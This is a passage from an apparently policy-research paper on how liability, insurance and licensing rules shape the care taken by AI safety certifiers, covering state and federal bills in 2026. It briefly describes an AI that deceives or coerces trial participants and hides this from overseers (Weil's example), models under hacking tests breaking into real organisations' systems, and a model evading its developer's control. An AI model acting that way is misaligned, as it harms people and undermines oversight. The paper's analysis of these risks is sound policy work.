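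Michigan also had more old tanks at the start, and therefore more room to improve as federal standards tightened everywhere. If its leaks had fallen by the same percentage as those in Illinois, its later rate would have been about 3.5 leaks per 100 facilities. On that comparison the extra reduction is 0.9, which is still large but well below 1.53. One state's switch is also a single event, however many tanks it involved. Yin and colleagues call for repeating the study in the nine other states that have since closed their funds to new claims.

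The main limitation for the question of calibration is that these figures count leaks without measuring their size. A small leak cost perhaps $60,000 to $100,000 to clean up in the early and mid-1990s, while a bad one could permanently close a town's wells. The figures would look the same if Michigan had prevented thousands of small leaks and none of the worst ones. Federal rules required only $1 million of coverage per leak, so an insurer that sold the minimum had no direct stake in whether a leak cost $2 million or $20 million.

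The study also compared two kinds of insurance. Before 1995, a public fund paid for Michigan owners' leaks and asked almost nothing in return. The study shows that priced insurance works better than nearly free insurance, but it can't show that insured firms are more careful than uninsured firms that fear lawsuits. Trout uses that harder comparison when asking whether insurance reduces harm. The 2025 review lists successes but also failures, including some insurers that underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged policyholders to tick boxes and hide information.

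Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that hurt people other than the customer. Evidence from leaking tanks can't confirm or refute this, because leaks were common enough for insurers to learn the odds from past claims. For small firms, however, insurers may easily encourage more care than fear of lawsuits does. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, conclude that fines after a leak give small tank owners too little reason to take care, since they can escape the fines by declaring bankruptcy.

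### When auditors have more or less to lose

Researchers can't measure auditors' care by counting spills, so they judge it from the auditors' reports. One common measure is the going-concern warning, in which an auditor states that a client may not survive the coming year. Failing to warn about a client that then collapses is a kind of false pass, while warning about one that survives is a false alarm.

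An auditor can easily reduce false passes by warning more often. Suppose it has 1,000 struggling clients, of which 100 will fail. It warns about 200 and catches 60 of the failures. After a new law increases its liability, it warns about 300 and catches 70. False passes have dropped from 40 to 30, so the auditor looks more careful. But false alarms have risen from 140 to 230, and the share of warnings that prove right has fallen from 30% to 23%, so a lender would learn less from each warning.

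Congress reduced auditors' exposure to lawsuits in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. Investors had to set out their evidence of fraud in more detail before a case could go ahead, and an auditor that hadn't knowingly broken the law generally owed only its own share of the damages. Geiger and Raghunandan (2001), in *Bankruptcies, Audit Reports, and the Reform Act*, found that after the Act, auditors were less likely to have warned about companies that went on to go bankrupt.

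All of the companies in that sample failed, so the result means more false passes rather than fewer false alarms. The comparison is weak because the Act applied to the whole country at once, which left no unaffected group of auditors. The economy was also booming in the late 1990s, so an honest auditor might have expected more struggling companies to recover.

Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing states. New York largely follows the *Ultramares* rule, under which few outsiders can sue a careless auditor, while some other states let a wider group of lenders and investors sue. Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans (2016), in *State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting*, found that auditors were more likely to issue going-concern warnings to distressed clients in states where more outsiders could sue. This agrees with the finding about the 1995 Act, which reduced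 auditors' liability.

States differ in much besides liability, including their industries and courts, and investors in public companies can also sue under federal law wherever the company is based. An increase in warnings is hard to interpret without knowing how many were false alarms, since either better auditing or general nervousness among auditors would produce it.

Lennox and Li (2012), in *The Consequences of Protecting Audit Partners' Personal Assets from the Threat of Liability*, found no evidence that British audit firms did worse audits after becoming limited liability partnerships, which they could do from 2001. Partners in a traditional firm could lose their homes and savings if the firm couldn't pay a judgment, but a limited liability partnership protects their personal assets from most claims against the firm. The finding is awkward for the judgment-proof model, which implies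 that firms had less reason to be careful after converting.

This seems to conflict with *Bestfoods*, where protecting owners led to more harm, but the American effect came from financially weak subsidiaries, while most British audit firms had their own capital and insurance to lose. If claims large enough to exhaust both were very rare, partners' homes were never in much danger and protecting them changed little. The firms also chose whether and when to convert, and those most confident in their work may not have behaved like a typical firm.

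None of these main results are broken down by how much a client's failure would cost. They would look much the same whether an auditor gave an extra hour to every struggling client or gave all its extra hours to the one with $10 billion in debts. Companies publish their debts, so researchers could check whether a change in liability affects the warnings given to large borrowers more than to small ones.

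### Lower ratings that carried less information

The study of rating agencies comes closest to showing what certifiers do when their liability risk increases. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 made it easier for investors to bring fraud cases against the agencies. It also ended the agencies' exemption from liability as experts for ratings quoted in the official documents for a bond sale.

*Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compares ratings of corporate bonds before and after the Act. After the Act, rating agencies gave lower ratings and issued more false warnings, meaning poor ratings for companies that didn't default. Investors also reacted less to downgrades, which suggests that downgrades had become less informative. These findings suggest that liability did not make the agencies better at telling good borrowers from bad ones.

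Like the auditor in the example, the agencies had become more cautious but no better at telling safe bonds from risky ones. Lower ratings protect an agency because an investor who loses money on a highly rated bond may sue. A borrower with an unfairly low rating pays more interest but has little chance of winning a case.

Liability may not be the reason, however. Dimitrov and colleagues think the agencies were protecting their reputations, because the effect was stronger in industries where Fitch, the third-largest agency, had a small market share. They argue that Moody's and Standard & Poor's have more reputation to protect in those industries. The Act also followed a financial crisis that had made investors distrust the agencies, and that distrust alone could weaken the reaction to downgrades.

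Much of the new expert liability also never took effect, because the agencies first responded to the greater risk of being sued by avoiding the activity that created it. They refused to let companies quote their ratings in bond documents, and the Securities and Exchange Commission then allowed some issuers to leave the ratings out.

### Why polluters and certifiers respond differently

In both groups of studies, companies took less care when the law exposed them to less liability and more care when it exposed them to more, except for the British audit firms. The results of the extra care differed between the groups. Tank owners in Michigan had fewer leaks and small drillers in Texas broke fewer rules, while the rating agencies mainly issued more pessimistic ratings.

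This may be because the two kinds of firm have different ways to reduce their liability. A tank owner can replace a steel tank with a fibreglass one, which keeps the ground cleaner. To judge systems more accurately, a certifier has to find out something it doesn't know, which takes expensive work and may fail. Refusing more often is much cheaper, and it reduces the certifier's exposure whether or not it has learned anything. Where certifiers can't easily improve their tests, greater exposure would then lead them to refuse more systems and impose more conditions, whether the systems are safe or dangerous. This mechanism is a guess, since no study here compares certifiers that had good tests with certifiers that had poor ones.

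The lower ratings and extra warnings are also a sign that exposure to liability can outweigh the incentive to please paying clients. However, that incentive would be stronger for AI certifiers with many rivals than it was for the two dominant rating agencies.

The table lists what each study counted, and whether its main result distinguishes large harms from small ones.

| Study | What changed | What the researchers counted | Are harms sorted by size? |
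|---|---|---|---|
| Ringleb and Wiggins | Liability rules of the early 1970s | New small firms | No |
| Boomhower | Insurance became compulsory | Violations and production | No, but firms are |
| Akey and Appel | Parents gained protection | Toxic waste in the ground | Partly, by danger to people |
| Yin and colleagues | Private insurance replaced a state fund | Leaks | No |
| Geiger and Raghunandan | Auditors became harder to sue | Warnings before bankruptcies | No |
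| Anantharaman and colleagues | Liability to outsiders differed by state | Warnings to distressed clients | No |
| Lennox and Li | Partners' personal assets gained protection | Audit quality | No |
| Dimitrov and colleagues | Rating agencies became easier to sue | Ratings, false warnings and price reactions | No |

Boomhower sorted firms by wealth, which is an indirect way to study the same problem, because a poor firm facing a medium-sized harm is in much the same position as a rich firm facing an enormous one. The results from Texas and from *Bestfoods* therefore support the claim that a penalty stops working once it exceeds what a firm can pay. They don't show that care increases in proportion to harm below that point, which calibration also requires.

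In any case, these methods would not work for rare catastrophes. The Michigan study had data on thousands of leaks, but AI disasters might be so infrequent that researchers could wait a lifetime and still not know whether a law had made them rarer.

Researchers would have to measure something that happens more often, such as how many hours a certifier spends testing for each kind of danger, or which systems it refuses to certify. If those hours shifted towards the largest possible harms after the certifier became easier to sue, that would be better evidence of calibrated care than any of these eight studies offers. Certifiers would have to record their work in a form that researchers could compare, and a certifier that fears lawsuits may prefer not to keep such records.

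## What AI certifiers stand to lose in 2026

Economists have decades of records on polluters and financial auditors but almost none on AI certifiers. No American state has designated an IVO yet, and California, which has gone furthest, doesn't have to publish its criteria until 2027. But the laws and bills set out what a certifier could lose, and there are rough figures for what certifiers and developers could pay.

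### SB 813 from draft to law

In March 2025, State Senator Jerry McNerney turned SB 813, his bill on occupational therapists' patient records, into a scheme close to Ball's. Under the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025), the attorney general would designate private certifiers for three years at a time. If someone sued over an injury or property damage, the developer could use its certificate as an affirmative defence, which defeats a claim even if everything the victim alleges is true. Only intentional misconduct would remove the defence, whereas Ball's proposal would have left reckless and grossly negligent developers open to lawsuits.

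The draft let the attorney general revoke a certifier's designation if a model it had certified "causes a significant harm", whether or not the certifier was at fault. It didn't define "significant" or require the attorney general to act. The designation at risk would have been the same whether the harm came to $50 million or $5 billion.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed a very different law on September 9, 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire an IVO, and the state's Government Operations Agency decides who qualifies as one. The law also no longer includes the affirmative defence. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

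Suppose a careless developer has a 50% chance of losing in court, and evidence of an audit lowers that to 40%. It would then expect to pay $80 million after a $200 million harm and $800 million after a $2 billion harm. The audit reduces the expected payment, but that payment still grows in proportion to the harm, as long as the developer can pay. Under the 2025 draft, a certified developer would have paid nothing in either case. The final law therefore preserves most of the indirect exposure that the draft would have removed.

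The revocation rule changed too. The agency must write procedures for suspending or terminating an IVO, and those procedures must consider these grounds:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations
- conflicts of interest
- poor documentation
- conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

None of these depends on harm. A sloppy IVO could lose its designation before anyone is hurt, which is useful for preventing rare catastrophes. But an IVO that followed the standards could keep its designation after a disaster of any size. The law doesn't require the agency to treat a disaster as evidence of incompetence, or to treat sloppiness as more serious when the possible harm is larger, though the agency could do either.

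An IVO that loses its designation may not lose much. The rule about evidence in court applies to any audit that follows an identified standard and doesn't explicitly require an IVO to do the audit, so a developer could apparently get the same legal benefit from an ordinary auditor. Unless customers or later laws require IVOs, the designation will be worth little more than its prestige.

The law doesn't mention an IVO's own liability. It provides that failing to comply with one of its standards doesn't by itself establish liability, so victims must rely on the general law of negligence, under which it is uncertain whether a certifier owes strangers a duty.

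### Registered auditors and the governor's order

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. According to Mondaq (2026), from January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct certain AI audits in California without registering with the state. The rule covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Auditors can't review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general.

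Those records could matter in court. Each report must describe the results, the limits of the audit and how to fix any deficiencies. Victims of a later disaster might learn from the report that the auditor never tested for the danger that hurt them, while an auditor that did the work properly would have proof that it did. The law makes carelessness easier to prove, as long as the auditor records its work candidly.

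On September 18 Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some deadlines, including the agency's deadline for publishing its criteria for IVOs, which moved from January 2028 to May 1, 2027. The order also asks experts to advise by November 16, 2026, on stationing IVOs inside frontier AI companies and having them verify the companies' safety frameworks. An IVO with staff on site would see far more than one that reads documents, and would find it harder to claim later that it couldn't have known about a danger.

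### Ohio and Connecticut

Ohio's bill ties a certifier's licence to harm more closely than the California draft did. Under the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, as introduced, the attorney general must revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO verified causes a material harm of the type it was supposed to prevent. The only exception lets the attorney general first give the IVO a chance to fix the problem, if the public interest requires it.

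"Material" is presumably a low threshold, so an IVO could lose its licence over a fairly modest harm. Above that threshold, the penalty is the same however large the harm, as in the earlier example with a fixed trigger.

An Ohio IVO also chooses which risks to verify. If it applied to cover only privacy failures, it couldn't lose its licence under this clause over a model that helped someone build a weapon. Developers would want broader coverage, because verification protects them only against claims over the risks it covers. An IVO might charge more to cover catastrophic risks, or decline to cover them.

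For those risks, a verified developer is presumed not liable. To overcome that presumption, a victim needs clear and convincing evidence that the developer caused the injury through conduct the bill lists, such as acting recklessly, misleading the IVO or ignoring corrective action the IVO had prescribed. The list doesn't include ordinary carelessness, so if a developer and its IVO both negligently missed a danger, the victim would probably recover nothing from the developer. The bill doesn't provide a claim against the IVO either.

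Connecticut's legislature passed a smaller scheme in 2026, a pilot programme that runs from October 2027 to March 2031 with no more than five IVOs. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), a developer can show a court that an IVO verified its model, but only in a private suit over injury or property damage, and only for the risks the verification covered. It can't use the verification against the attorney general or a state agency, and it loses the benefit if it was reckless or misled the IVO.

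The state may revoke an IVO's approval after a harm that reflects "a material deficiency" in the IVO's methods. This rule is fairer than Ohio's to an IVO that did good work but was unlucky, and it gives IVOs a better reason to improve their methods. But a deficiency may be hard to prove when nobody agrees on the right tests. The act has no provision on whether victims can sue an IVO.

Fathom, which developed the IVO model, calls the evidence rule a meaningful incentive for developers to take part. The rule gives developers less than full protection, so they still have some reason to care whether an IVO finds real dangers.

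### Immunity for the largest harms

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would protect certifiers more than any of these. It would require the largest frontier developers to hire a federally licensed IVO, which would report on them at least every six months. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

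A licensed IVO would be immune from suit over losses that result "from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" of a model it assessed. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including weapons assistance that isn't publicly available, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control.

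Smaller harms would still fall under ordinary law. Suppose a careless IVO has $20 million, and courts would otherwise hold it liable. It would pay $10 million after a $10 million harm and $20 million after a $500 million harm, but nothing after a $5 billion harm. Its exposure would rise with the harm, level off when its money ran out, and drop to zero once the harm counted as a catastrophe. A court might also read the immunity more broadly, to cover a small loss from an attack that could easily have been catastrophic, and the IVO would then owe nothing for that loss either.

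The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of that term from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The defendant must have intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, known that it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. Victims would need clear and convincing evidence of this, and they couldn't demand the IVO's documents until a judge had ruled on any motion to dismiss.

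The exception doesn't cover property. If an IVO knowingly lied about a model that then did $5 billion in property damage without seriously injuring anyone, the owners couldn't sue the IVO. The IVO would lose its licence, and its staff might face prosecution for lying to the government, but neither penalty would compensate the owners.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office doesn't mention the immunity, and the bill doesn't give a reason for it. A likely reason is that the largest developers would have to hire an IVO, and a small firm might refuse to assess them if one mistake could bankrupt it. The bill also requires a yearly report to Congress on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand, so its sponsors evidently worry about a shortage.

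Developers would remain exposed to liability, because the summary says the bill preserves generally applicable state laws, which would normally include tort law. The FRONTIER Act therefore removes certifiers' direct exposure to liability for the largest harms but leaves their indirect exposure. The first version of SB 813 instead protected certified developers and left any claims against certifiers to the general law. The federal approach probably leaves the stronger incentive, because developers have so much more money to lose than certifiers.

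### A standard that depends on the size of the harm

Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, says the Act would make IVOs accountable by letting the government revoke the licences of those whose work fails in practice. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified didn't keep catastrophic risk acceptably low, unless the IVO showed that it had found the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out.

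The government could enforce this rule before any disaster, and it could order a new assessment at any time to check an IVO's findings. Under the standard, a model is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, which depends on both the likelihood and the size of the harm.

But the standard is much looser than the Hand formula, because it compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, regardless of whether another precaution would be worth its cost. Even before any testing, a model with $1 billion in benefits and a 0.1% chance of a $5 billion harm counts as acceptable, and it still would if the possible harm were $500 billion. In the earlier testing example, five rounds at $100,000 each were worth buying for the $5 billion harm, but this standard alone wouldn't require any. The bill requires the government to set minimum standards for assessments, which could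 be stricter.

### Illinois and the shield above $1 billion

Illinois considered protecting developers from liability for harms in the same range where the FRONTIER Act would protect certifiers. SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, would have shielded a developer from liability for "critical harms". The bill defined these as harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through certain acts by a model with no meaningful human involvement.

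The developer had to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model, follow the protocol before release, and not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It could also qualify by accepting European safety requirements or making a testing agreement with a federal agency. The bill did not require approval from a private certifier. Cutinello, reporting on a hearing about the bill, called it an OpenAI initiative.

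Under this bill, a careless developer could have been liable for a $900 million harm but not for a $1.1 billion one. Ball's optional threshold did the opposite, restoring some or all of a developer's liability for harms above it. Developers shielded by the bill would have had little reason to ask certifiers for tests aimed at the largest disasters, since they would no longer have been liable for those disasters.

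Experts told Fortune (2026) that Illinois's SB 3444 was unlikely to pass and called its approach to liability markedly weak. Anthropic backed a rival bill that covered safety plans, incident reports and harm to children. SB 3444 stalled on May 22, when the state senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

Illinois did enact a different law, SB 315, in July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says that from 2028 frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is at most 0.2% and 0.6% of yearly revenue for the smallest developer the audit rule covers. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and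 Carahsoft notes that it creates no private right to sue, so victims of a bad audit would need a claim under ordinary tort law.

The table compares the schemes that use IVOs or similar certifiers.

| Law or bill | Effect of certification on suits against the developer | Suits against the certifier | When the certifier can lose its licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 draft | Defeats them, except for intentional misconduct | Left to general law | After significant harm, or for poor conduct |
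| SB 813 as signed | Counts as evidence | Left to general law | For poor conduct |
| Ohio HB 628 | Creates a presumption against liability | Left to general law | After any material harm of the type it covers, or for poor conduct |
| Connecticut pilot | Counts as evidence in private suits | Left to general law | After harm that reveals deficient methods, or for poor conduct |
| FRONTIER Act | No protection in the sponsors' summary | Barred for catastrophes, except for physical injury from wilful misconduct | If models it verified are not acceptably safe, or for poor conduct |

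None of these texts requires a certifier to carry insurance or hold a minimum amount of money, although officials might be able to add such a requirement by regulation.

### What certifiers could pay

Victims who can sue a certifier can collect only what it has. The figures below are widely reported round numbers that mix donations with revenue, so they show only rough differences in scale.

AVERI, a non-profit founded to promote audits of frontier AI, had raised $7.5 million by January 2026. It mainly works on how such audits should be done, but its funding gives an idea of what a new organisation in this field can raise. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, received about $17 million in 2024 through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme.

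A certifier with $7.5 million could pay only 0.75% of a $1 billion loss, the threshold at which the FRONTIER Act counts property damage as catastrophic. If lax work adds a 0.1% chance of disaster, the certifier's expected loss is at most $7,500, however large the disaster, which is far too little to justify a $100,000 round of tests.

Such organisations may still be careful. People who could earn much more at a developer often join a safety non-profit because they worry about catastrophes, and METR has said that developers don't pay it for its evaluations. But these organisations' caution comes from their beliefs and their reputation with donors. A start-up that competes for developers' fees would have equally little to lose in court and might not share their motives.

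Large accounting firms are much richer. Deloitte's worldwide revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year. AB 1405 may ease their entry into AI auditing, because licensed accounting firms in good standing automatically satisfy some of its independence and reporting requirements, according to Mondaq. These firms also have large businesses outside AI to protect, which should help keep them honest, according to the *Rating the Raters* model.

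But Deloitte is a network of legally separate firms, and victims might be able to sue only the one that did the audit. The claimants in Munich face the same difficulty with TÜV SÜD. A large firm could also put its AI work in a small subsidiary, as the companies that Ringleb and Wiggins studied may have done with hazardous work. None of the laws and bills in the table prevents this.

### What developers could pay

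The leading AI developers have grown a great deal since 2025, when a commenter on Hyperdimensional said that a catastrophe would ruin most developers apart from the technology giants. Investors now value OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars each. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' copyright claims and kept growing. A harm just large enough to count as catastrophic under the FRONTIER Act would therefore be expensive for such a company but probably wouldn't ruin it.

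The claim is still right about much larger harms. A company's market value mostly reflects expected future profits, and a disaster could destroy those profits just as victims began to sue. A developer that spends more than it earns would have to raise new money from investors who knew that much of it would go to victims. Alphabet made about $100 billion in profit in 2024, mostly from advertising and other businesses that an AI disaster might leave intact. It might therefore survive a $500 billion judgment that could bankrupt a specialist AI developer.

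The size thresholds in the FRONTIER Act don't guarantee that a developer can pay victims either. A developer must hire an IVO if, over three years, it earned more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI. A company could meet both conditions while spending twice what it earned, and have little left to pay them.

Even so, a developer able to pay $100 billion has reason to weigh harms in proportion to their size up to a level about 13,000 times higher than a certifier with $7.5 million does. In practice, then, tort law could make a certifier care about a tenfold larger catastrophe mainly through the developer's liability.

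### What insurers will cover

Insurance could let victims collect more than a small certifier owns, but insurers have been trying to limit their exposure to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, released optional exclusions for generative AI that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion that also applied to errors and omissions policies, which cover professionals against claims that they did their work badly. A certifier would normally rely on this kind of policy, and if it carried such an exclusion, the certifier could have no cover for a false pass.

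Specialist insurers sell cover for AI risks, but they have typically offered only tens of millions of dollars per customer. If a certifier with $7.5 million bought $25 million of cover, victims could collect $32.5 million, or about 3% of a $1 billion loss. Developers can buy more cover, but still not enough for a catastrophe. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy told the newspaper that the amount was much lower.

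Insurers have good reason to be wary because thousands of businesses may use the same model, so a single fault could produce thousands of claims at once. A certifier that approved the model would be linked to all of them. An insurer of fuel tanks, by contrast, can expect most tanks not to leak at the same time. Insurers also have few past AI losses from which to estimate the odds, and none for the largest disasters.

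### When the test does the damage

Testing itself also harmed outsiders in 2026. Several times, AI models being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of real organisations, and outside evaluators were involved in some of these tests. The organisations had to pay to find the intruder and repair their systems before they could seek compensation. Official inquiries have concentrated on the developers, and no lawsuit against an outside evaluator was widely known by early October 2026.

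An evaluator that runs a test without proper isolation and lets a model attack a stranger's network might be easier to sue than one that issued a false pass. It resembles Lord Steyn's surveyor who drops a lit cigarette into the cargo. The losses from one break-in are also likely to be far below $1 billion, so the FRONTIER Act's immunity might not apply.

An evaluator worried about lawsuits could therefore see the tests most likely to reveal a catastrophic ability as the legally riskiest to run. If it runs a hacking test badly and harms someone, the victim may be able to trace the attack to it within days. Skipping the test exposes it to a claim only if a disaster follows, and under the FRONTIER Act it might not face one even then.

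## Proposals to make the penalty track the harm

Ordinary damages stop growing once a disaster costs more than the defendant owns, and for a small AI certifier even a fairly small disaster can exceed that limit. Scholars have proposed several ways around this problem, but most were designed for developers. A rule that disciplines a developer may have no effect on its certifier, or may even protect the certifier.

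### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that courts should make defendants pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a defendant's system caused a smaller accident that the defendant could pay for, and the accident suggested that the system could easily have done far more damage, the defendant would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages for the larger risk it took.

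Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces them into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore receive $20 million in punitive damages.

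That award matches the risk only if the smaller accident was certain to happen. If it had a 10% chance of happening, the company would on average pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Correcting this means dividing the expected catastrophic loss by the chance of the smaller accident:

punitive damages = (chance of catastrophe × size of catastrophe) / chance of the smaller accident

Suppose some conduct has a 1% chance of causing a $10 million harm and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The catastrophe adds $1 million of expected loss, but no court could collect damages for it because nobody could pay them. The smaller harm should therefore bring $100 million in punitive damages, since a 1% chance of paying $100 million costs $1 million on average. The award scales with the size of the catastrophe, so if the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the award should be $1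 billion.

This would work well even for a small certifier, if victims could sue it. A certifier with $50 million would have $40 million left after compensating the victims of the smaller harm. Since that harm has a 1% chance of occurring, the certifier's expected punitive payment is at most $400,000, which is the right charge for a one-in-a-million chance of a $400 billion loss. Its penalty would rise in proportion to the size of the catastrophe up to $400 billion, whereas ordinary compensation stops rising at $50 million. The limit is higher for the punitive penalty because the smaller accident is 10,000 times as likely as the catastrophe.

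American law limits proposals that rely on punitive damages. Such damages traditionally require malice or recklessness, which Weil concedes victims could seldom prove in AI cases. The Constitution also limits their size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected a punitive award of $145 million on top of $1 million in compensation. The Court said that few awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy due process, and that when compensation is already substantial, an equal punitive award might be the limit.

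The $100 million award in the example is ten times the compensation, and the award in Weil's clinical trial is 200 times. A court that capped the award at nine times the compensation would award $90 million in the example, and one that capped it at an equal amount would award $10 million. Under either cap, the penalty would again be the same whether the possible catastrophe was $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

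The Supreme Court has sometimes considered potential harm when reviewing punitive damages. In *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages in a case with only $19,000 in actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme might have cost its victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and in a lawsuit over a smaller accident, that includes nearly everyone a catastrophe would hurt.

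Weil replies that state courts or legislatures could reform punitive damages. Such reforms could remove the malice requirement but not the constitutional limit, which a statute can't override. A legislature might have more success with a civil penalty paid to the state, since the ratio in *State Farm* doesn't directly govern such penalties. However, the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

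Trout doubts that the threat would change much even if it were lawful, because juries' estimates would vary widely and a company might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than good safety work. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk relies on some estimate of the risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after seeing how a particular system failed. Seeing the failure helps a jury decide whether the system was deceptive, but it helps much less in choosing between a one-in-a-million and a one-in-100,000 chance of catastrophe, a difference that would change the award tenfold.

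A company could also try to prevent the warning without making the catastrophe less likely. Suppose a cheap filter halves the chance of the $10 million harm but doesn't change the chance of the $1 trillion loss. If the court knows this, the correct award doubles from $100 million to $200 million, and the expected charge for the catastrophe stays at $1 million. If the court still awards $100 million, the company saves an average of $500,000 in punitive damages, and society gets half as many warnings.

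Concealment is harder to correct, because no damages formula applies to an accident that nobody traces to the system. A certifier facing awards under such a formula would have a new reason to keep quiet about a near miss or help its client settle privately.

Weil concedes that the method fails if warnings are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small harms don't also reduce the large risk, but sees no strong reason to expect either. The break-ins during hacking tests in 2026 suggest that some dangers come with warnings, though others, such as a model that helps someone build a weapon, might not.

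### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Insurance can replace an uncertain payment after a disaster with a certain yearly one. The earlier certifier had only $50 million to lose, so it expected a 0.1% chance of a $5 billion harm to cost it $50,000, and it skipped a $200,000 test. If the law makes it insure the full $5 billion, a fair premium for the added risk is $5 million. An insurer that can verify the test was done will stop charging for that risk, so the certifier saves $5 million in premiums by spending $200,000 on the test.

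Suppose instead that the insurer can't tell whether the certifier ran the test, and charges the same premium either way. The certifier now has less reason to take care than it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay the $50 million that the certifier would otherwise lose. Economists call this moral hazard. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm only if insurers' efforts to monitor and prevent losses outweigh moral hazard.

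The required amount of cover also matters. With only $100 million of cover, the lax certifier pays a premium of $100,000 and still expects to lose $50,000 of its own assets, for a total of $150,000, which is less than the price of the test.

A certifier probably can't buy full cover, because specialist AI insurers sell far smaller policies. Trout expects insurers to refuse catastrophic AI risks, exclude much of the danger, or charge more than 10% of the policy's limit. At that rate, a $5 billion policy would cost over $500 million a year, and a law requiring one would put certifiers out of business.

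A minimum asset rule needs no insurer. Requiring $200 million in assets would be enough to make the certifier buy the $200,000 test, but it would exclude most non-profits and start-ups, including careful ones, the drawback Shavell identified. Theory doesn't settle whether an asset rule or an insurance requirement is better. Trout reads the literature as favouring asset rules where a firm mainly controls the chance of an accident, and insurance where it mainly controls its size, but a certifier influences both.

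Trout recommends requiring a few major AI developers to carry insurance, and only against catastrophic risks. A broad requirement with limits of around $100 million would let insurers exclude catastrophes or wait to estimate the odds from claims. The largest companies would also satisfy it through captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, so no outsider would judge the risk. Trout would therefore ban pure captives and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that the developers own together. Members of a mutual have a reason to monitor one another because they share the losses.

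One objection is that nobody knows how to price an AI catastrophe. Trout examined how insurers priced other extreme risks and found that they did fairly well when they knew what kind of disaster to expect, as with nuclear accidents, but badly with disasters they hadn't imagined, such as the attacks of September 11 and the business losses from long pandemic lockdowns. Trout replies that governments and markets didn't foresee those disasters either.

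In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) suggest requiring developers to carry insurance for more than they could pay themselves. But they point out that insurers normally insist on a limit, and that some researchers think people overstate insurers' ability to influence their customers. A private insurer would also have no reason to charge for the risk of human extinction, since nobody would be left to make a claim.

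The liability rule affects an insurer's incentives. Under negligence, courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry, so a single insurer could keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards low. Trout warns that such an insurer might avoid safety research that would raise those standards. Strict liability removes this incentive, and Ramakrishnan's case for negligence has to outweigh that advantage.

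Compulsory insurance for developers could also improve certifiers without exposing them to lawsuits. An insurer that could lose $1 billion wants to know whether a model is dangerous and gains nothing from a lenient certificate. If insurers chose the certifiers, or gave discounts only for certificates they trusted, strict certifiers would have a customer who wanted accuracy.

### The nuclear model

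The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited how much American nuclear operators could owe after an accident and made them buy insurance up to the limit. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes adapting this for AI. The rule would cover events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer would be strictly liable, and nobody else would be liable. Its liability would be capped well above its own assets, and it would have to insure the difference.

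Victims would not have to prove carelessness or work out which of several companies to sue. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so none could undercut the others by skimping on inspections. According to Trout, the nuclear industry's main liability insurer employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts premiums based on what the engineers find.

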